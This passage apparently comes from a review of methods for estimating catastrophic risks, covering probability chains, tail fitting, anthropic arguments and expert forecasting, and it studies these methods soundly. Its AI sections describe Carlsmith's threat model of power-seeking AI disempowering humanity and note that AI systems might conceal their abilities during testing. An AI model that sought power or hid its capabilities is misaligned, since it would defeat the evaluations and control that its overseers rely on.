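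A simple example shows how large this error can be. Suppose a disaster needs four steps, and each has a 10% chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance of all four is $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance of some shared condition, such as a fire or a political crisis, which raises the chance of every step to 60%. For each step to keep its overall 10% chance, its chance without the condition must be about 7.4%. The chance of all four is then

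$$0.05 \times 0.6^4 + 0.95 \times 0.0737^4 \approx 0.0065$$

This is 0.65%, about 65 times the earlier answer, although every step taken by itself is exactly as likely as before. Nearly all of it comes from the cases in which the shared condition holds. Someone watching the steps happen one by one should become steadily more confident that it does hold, and should expect the next step more strongly each time:

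| Steps that have happened | Chance that the shared condition holds | Chance of the next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% |
| One | 30% | 23% |
| Two | 78% | 48% |
| Three | 97% | 58% |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.65% again, so multiplication is safe as long as the probabilities are truly conditional.

Shared causes have the opposite effect when any one of several routes is enough. Four independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 34% chance that at least one succeeds. With the shared condition, that chance falls to 30% because successes tend to occur together. Ignoring dependence is therefore most dangerous where safety relies on several things not all failing at once.

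A Bayesian network lets the analyst include the shared condition explicitly. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means the first affects the probabilities of the second. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. In the example, the shared condition would be a node with arrows to all four steps. When the analyst enters new evidence at any node, the network uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the others, as in the table above.

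Beard and colleagues note that every fault tree has an equivalent Bayesian network, so in principle analysts lose nothing by switching to a network. But they have to supply many more probabilities, and when evidence is sparse, the result may depend heavily on the prior probabilities they chose.

### Chains that end in nuclear war

Hellman applied the chain method to nuclear deterrence in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He considered only wars that begin with a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, and multiplied four quantities:

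$$\underbrace{0.06}_{\text{triggering events per year}} \times \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{3}}_{\text{becomes a crisis}} \times \underbrace{0.1 \text{ to } 0.5}_{\text{nuclear weapon used}} \times \underbrace{0.1 \text{ to } 0.5}_{\text{full-scale war}}$$

Multiplying the four numbers in Hellman's chain gives a probability between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. The first two numbers come from three triggering events in about fifty years, one of which became a crisis. Their product is one crisis in fifty years, and it would be the same however many triggering events Hellman had counted. The estimate therefore rests on one historical crisis and two judgements about what might have followed it. Beard and colleagues add that Hellman openly selected evidence to avoid appearing alarmist, which makes the result hard to read as a neutral best estimate.

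A chain with a single starting point also leaves out every other way a war could begin. In *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (2018), Baum, Robert de Neufville and Anthony Barrett set out fourteen interrelated scenarios, which differ in whether a conventional war or a crisis comes first, whether escalation is deliberate, and whether a false alarm or a terrorist's bomb plays a part. They also collected sixty historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, as a first step towards putting numbers into the model.

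This is much better coverage than Hellman's, but with more routes, analysts also have more dependence to account for. A leader is more likely to believe a false alarm in the middle of a crisis than on a quiet day, so an analyst can't estimate the false-alarm route from the average rate of false alarms. Analysts can use the incidents to help estimate how often trouble starts, but they still have to rely on judgement to estimate how often it ends in war, as Hellman did for his last two numbers.

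### One model, two answers

The two estimates of pandemic risk that differed by more than seven orders of magnitude came from an even shorter chain. Some virologists were modifying influenza viruses to study how they spread between mammals. Both sides estimated the chance that such work would cause a pandemic by multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then spreads out of control.

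In a 2014 estimate, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby took the infection rate from American records of high-containment laboratories, which showed four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory each year. They put the chance that an infection would spread uncontrolled at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of uncontrolled spread of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that one laboratory does the work. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam had carried out some of the experiments, replied in 2015 that such an accident would happen there less than once in 33 billion years.

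Most of the difference comes from how much credit each side gave to precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of laboratories in general. Fouchier argued that his own laboratory was much safer because it had stricter containment and trained, vaccinated staff, so he used a lower infection rate. He also used a lower probability of spread, since doctors could quarantine an exposed worker and give them antiviral drugs.

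Fouchier had a point about the reference class, because the average laboratory may be a poor guide to an unusually careful one. But precautions probably can't justify a number as small as his unless they fail almost independently. Quarantine and prompt treatment both depend on somebody noticing the exposure and reporting it. If even one exposure in 1,000 goes unreported, both precautions fail together in that case, and adding more precautions that depend on reporting won't reduce the risk much further. The higher estimate rests on records of only four infections, which are too few to show how much the risk varies between laboratories. A more elaborate model probably wouldn't narrow the disagreement, but more data on accidents and unreported exposures would.

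### A chain of premises about AI

The best-known chain for AI is a series of premises in an argument. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers whether AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform people at powerful tasks might take control from humanity by 2070. It gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
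|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over \$1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
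| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all the premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about, even though showing such changes is one of the main reasons to use a chain.

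He rightly describes the numbers as unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Lowering each of the first five premises by just 15 percentage points gives about 1%, and raising each by 15 gives about 17%. The figures also date from 2021, and AI has advanced quickly since then. Someone who now considers the first premise certain, but changes nothing else, would get about 8%.

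Several critics think this format makes the estimate too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the total. If every premise is really 99% likely but a cautious forecaster never goes above 90%, twenty premises give at most 12% when the right answer is 82%. People also find it hard to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true, so they give something close to the probability of each step by itself, which is the mistake in the dependence example. The conclusion may also be true even if some of the premises are false.

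In a well-known example, the statistician Nate Silver estimated in 2015 that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who has survived four stages has shown strengths that should raise his odds in the fifth. Trump won the nomination, though this doesn't prove that the estimate was unreasonable, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

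Carlsmith accepts that all three problems are possible, and says the third definitely applies because his premises give a lower bound on the probability of catastrophes of this kind. But he also argues that some outcomes do require many conditions, that a short argument can make it hard to see how many, and that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He also rewrote it with premises that described things going well, and got the same result.

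These checks are weaker than they look because Carlsmith already had the six-premise version in mind, as he partly admits. Giving different versions to people who hadn't seen the original would be more informative. Until someone does this, the objection is a good reason to distrust very small products of many middling probabilities, but we won't know how far to raise them.

### From a chain to a working AI risk model

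Carlsmith used a single set of judgements about one very large event. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic method for misuse and other risks. The method is meant to produce figures that regulators can compare with a limit, as in American aviation, where catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

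The method has six steps. Analysts first choose scenarios. In the case of cyberattacks, combining the kinds of attacker, target and method gave 560 possibilities, so Murray and colleagues selected a smaller representative set. Next, the analysts build a model of each scenario. Ignoring uncertainty, the expected damage in a year is

$$N \times a \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k) \times D$$

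where $N$ is the number of people or groups trying, $a$ is how many attempts each makes in a year, the $p_i$ are the chances of getting through each stage, and $D$ is the damage from a success.

The third step is to estimate these quantities without AI, using past incidents where possible. Murray and colleagues tested this step by sending an expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified. The expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, in a field with many past cases for comparison.

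The analysts then choose measurable indicators of what an AI system can do, usually its scores on benchmark tests. In the fifth step, experts, or language models imitating them, judge how each quantity would change if an AI could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. Each run takes all its inputs from a single expert, so a consistently pessimistic expert produces pessimistic totals instead of having their estimates averaged with those of other experts. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to cyber risk, with nine security experts estimating the effect of AI.

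Murray and colleagues acknowledge their simplifications. They assign no probability to routes missing from the model. They also ignore the likelihood that more people would try if success became easier, which would increase $N$ and the $p_i$ together. The experts' ranges cover uncertainty about the average outcome, not the full spread of outcomes, so the method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those risks separately, which limits the method's usefulness for global catastrophes.

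Murray and colleagues also identify a shared cause that could affect every scenario. Tests may understate what an AI can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the system concealed its abilities. Every estimate derived from the tests would then be too low. They expect this possibility to matter more than any other input in a model that included it.

Dividing a scenario into narrow steps makes each one easier to judge and shows where a precaution would help. But a detailed model leaves out routes that nobody has listed, which experts can allow for when they judge a whole stage. Long chains may therefore produce low estimates even if experts are willing to assign high probabilities to individual steps.

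In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose a Bayesian network that analysts would keep updating to see how close AI is bringing the world to an intolerable level of risk. Analysts could also run it backward, assuming the threshold has been crossed and asking which causes are most likely. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, presents this and the six-step method as the field's two main approaches.

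Jackson and colleagues' approach differs from Murray and colleagues' mainly in its emphasis on updating as evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees, which they consider too static, and to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs established historical data. But Murray and colleagues already use a Bayesian network to combine their estimates, and they run Monte Carlo simulations on experts' judgements.

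How far new data moves a network's estimates depends on the weight its builders give to the original judgements. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of imaginary cases. Suppose an expert puts the chance of some step at 10%, and the step then happens in four of ten real cases. If the expert's view counts as 20 cases, the updated estimate is $(2+4)/(20+10)$, or 20%. If it counts as 200, the estimate rises only to 11%. With so few real cases, the choice of weight matters nearly as much as the estimate itself.

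Updating the numbers in a network isn't enough if its arrows are wrong. Jackson and colleagues say that analysts must also regularly review the network's structure. They warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand for security products, and say that no objective data yet exist for validating a network of intolerable AI risks.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic doubt about applying these engineering methods to AI. Nobody can divide a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can with a power grid, and the system may find routes to harm that its assessors did not anticipate. The paper compares assessing such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

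One approach is to examine a wide range of possible harms in less depth, and to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. Such bands suit the quality of the evidence better than an exact figure such as 5.1%. A broad search should also find more of the routes to harm that a narrower one would miss, though not all of them. A band can still be wrong by more than its width if the assessors have overlooked a cause shared by several events. Blocking one route may also raise the probability of another, because attackers adapt.

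## Estimating from smaller disasters and from survival so far

An event chain needs a probability for every step. If a hazard has already caused smaller disasters, analysts can instead fit a curve to the sizes of those disasters and read off the chance of one far larger than any on record. The usual curve is a power law:

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

Here $X$ is the size of a disaster, $x_0$ is the smallest size that counts, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the chance of a disaster falls as its size increases. For epidemics that kill at least a million people, $x_0$ is one million deaths, so an epidemic that killed eight billion, roughly everyone alive, would be 8,000 times that size. If $\alpha$ is 1, one in 8,000 of these epidemics would be that bad. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, about one in 89 would be.

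The choice of curve can matter even more than $\alpha$. Suppose one influenza pandemic in ten kills more than a million people. Under a power law with $\alpha = 1$, one in a hundred kills more than ten million. Under an exponential curve, only one in ten billion does. Beard and colleagues found analysts using an exponential curve for influenza and power laws for biological attacks and solar flares. They also quote a researcher who compared his estimate for severe solar storms with a colleague's and could conclude only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

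### Biological attacks

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used a power law to estimate the risk of human extinction from bioterrorism. They assumed one attack a year, based on lists of 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 terrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014. Earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism had put $\alpha$ at about 0.5, which makes an attack about a third as likely each time the death toll goes up tenfold. Starting from one death, the chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is

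$$(5\times 10^9)^{-0.5} \approx 0.000014$$

They guessed that one in ten attacks on that scale would lead to extinction, for example by causing society to break down. This gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million per year.

They made a similar estimate for war, using data on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. With $\alpha = 0.41$, about one war in 10,000 would kill more than five billion people. They assumed a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons were responsible for such a toll, and a 10% chance that extinction followed. This gives an extinction risk from biological warfare of 1 in 2 million per year.

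Because these answers extrapolate from one death to five billion, changing $\alpha$ by 0.1 changes them about ninefold. The starting rate is also too high, because the formula gives the share of *fatal* attacks that kill more than five billion people, and most of the recorded incidents killed nobody. The only fatal terrorist incident was the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, and the 24 crimes caused one death. That is roughly one fatal incident every sixteen years, so an estimate based on fatal incidents would be about sixteen times lower.

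The formula also doesn't cap deaths at the size of the population. Nearly four-fifths of the probability it gives to attacks that kill more than five billion people is for attacks that kill more than eight billion, which is about the world's population. An analyst could count all of those as extinctions, which would make the one-in-ten guess much too low, or rule them out, which would cut the chance of more than five billion deaths almost fivefold. The attack data can't be used to determine which is right.

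Changed conditions are probably the most serious difficulty. Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, while a biological attack that killed billions would almost certainly have to, so the small attacks in the data may be poor evidence about a large one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that historical data leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced weapons easier to build. Better vaccines and surveillance could instead lower the risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their figures initial guesses that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. They also cite an informal survey at a 2008 conference, where the median estimate of the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 was 2%, more than a hundred times their annual figure for terrorism.

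### Epidemics

There are better data on large epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average toll was 4.9 million and the median was 76,000, so a few enormous epidemics account for most of the deaths. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve to the epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, roughly a third of the total, and got an $\alpha$ of about 0.62. (They report its inverse, $\xi = 1.62$.)

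A power law with $\alpha$ of 1 or less has an infinite mean. In practice, the average of a growing sample never settles down, because sooner or later a new disaster outweighs all the earlier ones. But an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, so the true mean must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by stretching the scale before they fit the curve. If $Y$ is the death toll, $L$ the smallest toll that counts and $H$ the world population, they replace $Y$ with

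$$Z = L - H\log\left(\frac{H-Y}{H-L}\right)$$

With a population of 7.7 billion, a toll of 150 million is stretched to about 151 million, so the scale hardly changes in the range where there are data. A toll of 7 billion becomes 18.5 billion, and 7.7 billion becomes infinite. The curve is fitted to the stretched tolls and the results are converted back, so no epidemic in the model can kill more people than exist. This gives a mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold. The plain average for recorded epidemics above the threshold is only 13.9 million, because it leaves out possible epidemics larger than any so far.

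Their fitted values imply that about 1% of epidemics above the threshold would kill more than a billion people, but this estimate is very uncertain. Lowering or raising $\xi$ by one standard error, with the other fitted value unchanged, gives 0.2% or 3%. Cirillo and Taleb also tested the effect of unreliable records by randomly changing every death toll by up to 20%, ten thousand times, and $\xi$ stayed above 1. This is a mild test for ancient epidemics, whose estimated tolls may be wrong by far more than 20%, perhaps mostly in the same direction.

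Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same data and found them compatible with a power law, but curves without a fat tail could explain them equally well. Curves that fit the recorded epidemics can therefore give different probabilities for much larger ones, and the existing data are not enough to choose between them.

Old epidemics also happened when the world's population was much smaller. The Antonine plague of 165–180 killed about 7.5 million people, or 3.7% of everyone alive, which would be about 283 million people today. Cirillo and Taleb report that their conclusions hold if they rescale every toll in this way. But rescaling adjusts only for population, not for antibiotics, vaccines or air travel.

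A fitted tail may help a government decide how much to spend on precautions, but it contains no mechanism of infection, so it can't help anyone choose between closing schools and vaccinating nurses. Cirillo and Taleb therefore go too far when they argue that governments should never use epidemic models like the one with $S$, $I$ and $R$ for precautionary risk management, on the grounds that such models give reassuring averages and miss the extremes.

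### Two hundred thousand years of survival

An absence of disasters is also evidence. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked how high the natural risk of extinction could be, given that humans have already lasted so long. If the risk is a constant $\mu$ per year, the chance of surviving $t$ years is $e^{-\mu t}$. At an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is

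$$e^{-200{,}000/14{,}000} \approx 0.0000006$$

This is less than one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a natural risk that high almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving is about 10%, which makes higher risks unlikely but doesn't exclude them. The limits are tighter if the record starts earlier:

| Start of the record | Years survived | Annual risk at which survival has a 10% chance | Annual risk at which survival has a one-in-a-million chance |
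|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The method doesn't need a list of hazards, so it covers natural dangers that nobody has thought of. Its result also agrees with other evidence. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and there have been only about 18 mass extinctions in the last 541 million years. The evidence closest to conflicting with it is an estimate that very large volcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years, which is nearly as often as the upper limit on the extinction rate. But such eruptions needn't kill everyone. Communities in South Africa continued to thrive after the largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago.

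The bound applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses did not exist for nearly all of those 200,000 years, so human survival over that period is no evidence about how dangerous they are. Only the years since a technology appeared count, and for nuclear weapons those years are too few to rule out anything but a high annual risk.

Some risks are only partly natural. Travellers can now carry a new disease around the world, and a government could mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The bound is still somewhat useful in these cases. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions must have multiplied the risk from natural disease at least fourteenfold for it to carry a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of extinction.

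They also suspect that human-made risks are much larger than natural ones. If Kennedy was right about the odds of war in 1962, and one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their highest limit. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, so this example only illustrates how easily a human-made risk could exceed that limit.

### The anthropic shadow

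People can't find in their own past a disaster that would have prevented them from existing. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes deadly natural events look rarer than they are. (In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom had made a similar criticism of safety arguments for particle colliders.)

Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a given period, and the inhabitants of each planet have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. About 500 planets have no eruption, and people survive on about 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or one in eleven, have had an eruption. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times this frequency.

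The gap grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. If nobody could survive an eruption, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, however common such eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical frequencies for events of that kind. They think the problem is smaller when we have evidence from beyond Earth. For example, astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, and those explosions couldn't have killed our ancestors.

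Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that there is no such bias. The calculation starts from a known chance of eruption and works out what survivors will find. We are in the opposite position, since we know what we found and want to know the chance. Suppose a planet has survived eleven periods with exactly one eruption. We can compare two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption in each period:

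| | Chance of eruption is 1 in 2 | Chance of eruption is 1 in 11 | Which is favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by about 280 times |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 1 in 2, by about 4 times |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by about 72 times |

The second row is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe, and Thomas agrees that it is real. But the first row outweighs it. Overall, the evidence favours 1 in 11 exactly as much as one head in eleven tosses favours a coin with a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a fair coin. Once we know how many eruptions there were, we learn nothing more about how often eruptions happen from the fact that none of them was fatal.

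Thomas argues that survival can count as evidence even though we couldn't have observed anything else, because what matters is what the evidence supports. Suppose you fish with a net that has six-inch holes. Catching no small fish is normally not evidence about whether the pond contains any. But if you know that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the holes themselves are evidence that there are no small ones.

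He also imagines a Martian, Jill, who studies Earth's history from a safe distance. She could have found a dead planet, so nobody would deny that she can treat Earth's survival as evidence. Jack, on Earth, knows the same facts about eruptions. They differ only in that each knows which of the two they are, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

Thomas's argument depends on the principle that people should match their confidence to known chances, even if the outcome affects how many people will exist. He developed a version of this principle in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021), and he expects some readers to dispute it. Under one rival view, the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who ever exists.

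Even this view may not support anthropic shadow. An online essay, *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, applies the view to two equally likely kinds of world, one with a 99% chance of nuclear extinction and the other with a 10% chance. Someone alive after the Cold War should lower their probability of being in the more dangerous kind to 1.1%. The calculation assumes that half the people in any surviving world live after the Cold War, and other population assumptions could change the figure.

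The dispute makes little difference to the bound on natural extinction. A species must survive for some time before it can study its own past, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this could bias their result. In their simplest model, where this ability arises by chance, the correction moves the strictest limit only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. The correction is small because, if extinction were very likely, the few species that developed the ability would have done so unusually fast and would have short histories.

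The bound fails only if developing science takes an almost fixed time of nearly 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks no correction is needed even then, because the correction takes it as given that observers would eventually appear and so discards much of the evidence that survival provides.

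Thomas's case seems strong, but short records are still weak evidence for ordinary reasons. A single period with no eruption favours a 1 in 11 chance of an eruption over a 1 in 2 chance by less than two to one. His example also assumes that Jack already knows what share of eruptions are fatal, and nobody knows the equivalent share for most threats to humanity.

### Counting near misses

Gordon Woo, who writes on the mathematics of natural catastrophes, proposes sometimes including near misses in the record, because very rare events are likely to be underrepresented in it. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid of a size that has a 0.4% chance of hitting Earth each year. There is a 67% chance that a century passes without such an impact, so an estimate of the risk based only on a hundred-year record would probably be zero.

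For asteroids, near misses can solve much of this problem. Geometry determines how much each near miss should count. Ignoring gravity, an asteroid is a hundred times as likely to pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre as to hit the planet. At an impact rate of 0.4% a year, astronomers would expect about forty such passes in a century, which is enough to estimate the impact rate fairly well.

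There is no equivalent for nuclear war. If each of the sixty incidents that Baum, de Neufville and Barrett collected had carried an independent 1% chance of war, the chance of getting through all of them without war would have been 55%. At 0.1% each, it would have been 94%. Counting incidents therefore has much the same weakness as counting peaceful years, because survival does little to distinguish between these probabilities.

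A single disputed incident can also dominate the total. If the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis was one in three, Kennedy's lower figure, the crisis adds an average of 0.5% a year over Hellman's sixty-six years. At Bundy's 1 in 100, it adds 0.015%. Historians could agree on everything that happened in October 1962 and still disagree about the probability, because it depends on what people would have done if events had gone slightly differently.

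Analysts can agree on how many safeguards failed in a near miss and still disagree about how close it came to war. If three out of four failed, one analyst may conclude that war nearly broke out, while another may think the last safeguard was by far the most reliable and would have held almost every time. To resolve this, they would need to know how often the last safeguard fails when the other three have failed, and there may be only one case to learn from.

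## Expert judgement as an input and how it has been tested

When analysts have one case or none to learn from, they usually ask experts for a number. Hellman's chain for nuclear war ends in two of his own judgements, and Murray and colleagues rely on experts to estimate how much an AI system would help an attacker. This is often reasonable, since an engineer who has never seen a particular valve fail may still know a lot about valves. But experts tend to be overconfident, and when they judge the risk of a catastrophe, they get no feedback on whether they were right.

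Experts' answers also depend on how the interviewer asks the question. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people, and they disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim then asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and had them imagine what such a disease would need to be like. After that, only one still called it impossible, on the grounds that public health authorities would always stop it in time. The others gave fairly similar estimates. Their answers don't show whether Manheim had corrected a failure of imagination or had merely talked them into accepting the possibility.

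### Delphi rounds

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s to draw on a group of experts without the social pressures of a meeting. The experts start from the same briefing and answer in rounds, and anyone with an extreme answer has to justify it. Because the summaries they see between rounds are anonymous, junior researchers can contradict famous ones, who can change their minds without embarrassment.

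Murray and colleagues use a variant of Delphi called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts discuss their answers openly and revise them, and the organisers combine the revised answers. IDEA doesn't aim for consensus, so experts aren't tempted, as they may be in Delphi, to move towards the group just to avoid holding it up. Neither procedure does much to correct a bias that all the experts share.

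Eliciting expert judgement can take a lot of time and many experts. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months. A US assessment of five nuclear plants, published in 1990, involved several hundred experts and took several years. Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from each expert to complete a single risk model.

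Combining the answers causes a further problem when they feed into a chain of events. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that somebody builds a superintelligent AI, and the chance that it would then cause human extinction:

| Expert | AI is built | Extinction, if built | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The median expert puts the chance of extinction by this route at 9%, but multiplying the median estimates for each step gives 25%. Murray and colleagues avoid this discrepancy in their simulations by keeping each expert's answers together.

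### Weighting experts by their answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers choose questions from the experts' own field whose answers they know or can soon find out. For each one, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. If the expert judges her own uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above her highest. Her calibration score is

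$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, the $p_i$ are the expected shares (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%), the $s_i$ are the actual shares, and $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. $C$ is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

An expert might give a median and a 90% range for each of twenty questions. Her calibration score is 1 if one true answer falls below her range, one falls above it, and nine fall within it on each side of her median. If three fall outside at each end and seven fall within the range on each side of the median, the score is about 0.10. If five fall in each of these four parts, so that half the answers lie outside her ranges, it is about 0.00014. The organisers multiply this score by a second one that rewards narrow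 ranges, and they can exclude anyone whose calibration is too poor. An overconfident expert therefore has almost no influence, even if she is eminent.

Beard and colleagues report that Cooke's weighting has beaten simple averaging in several studies. It suits subjects like the melting of ice sheets, where experts can answer test questions about existing measurements, but not existential risk, where there is no set of past extinctions to ask about. Organisers could ask about smaller or nearer events instead, but Beard and colleagues saw no obvious way to find out how skill at short-term forecasts relates to skill at long-term ones.

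Consistency over time is a poor substitute for a record of accurate predictions. Bamber and Aspinall asked experts on sea-level rise the same question two years apart, without letting them look up their first answers. An expert whose answer changed might have been guessing both times or learned something in between.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Roughly half of its 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biology. The rest were mostly "superforecasters", people who have predicted world events with unusual accuracy. Most of those predictions concerned the near future, and Beard and colleagues note that superforecasters do considerably worse on questions about events more than twelve months away.

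Participants in the tournament first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams with members of their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments before giving their last answers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the institute rewarded both accuracy and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasters can't be rewarded after extinction, so on the long-run questions the institute asked participants to predict what other forecasters would say. This gives participants a reason to think carefully but can't reward them for being right about the long-run outcomes.

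The table gives the median estimates for the period up to 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered disease | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

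The two groups' median forecasts were within a factor of about two on nuclear catastrophe but differed by a factor of a hundred on extinction from an engineered disease. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion didn't materially change either group's forecasts, so the disagreement probably wasn't due to one group lacking facts that the other could supply. The experts may have known more. It's also likely that people who already think a danger is large are more inclined to become experts on it, and the medians don't help to distinguish these explanations.

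### What happened to the near-term forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores for these questions. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

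| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four tests alone favours the experts by only two to four to one, and together they favour the experts by somewhat more than that. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1, but the tests aren't independent, since all four came out as they did because AI in general advanced faster than people expected. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

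This doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction. Someone who expected AI to improve slowly should now expect powerful systems sooner, which leaves more of the century for them to do harm. But people who agree on how fast AI is improving can still disagree completely about whether it would act against people.

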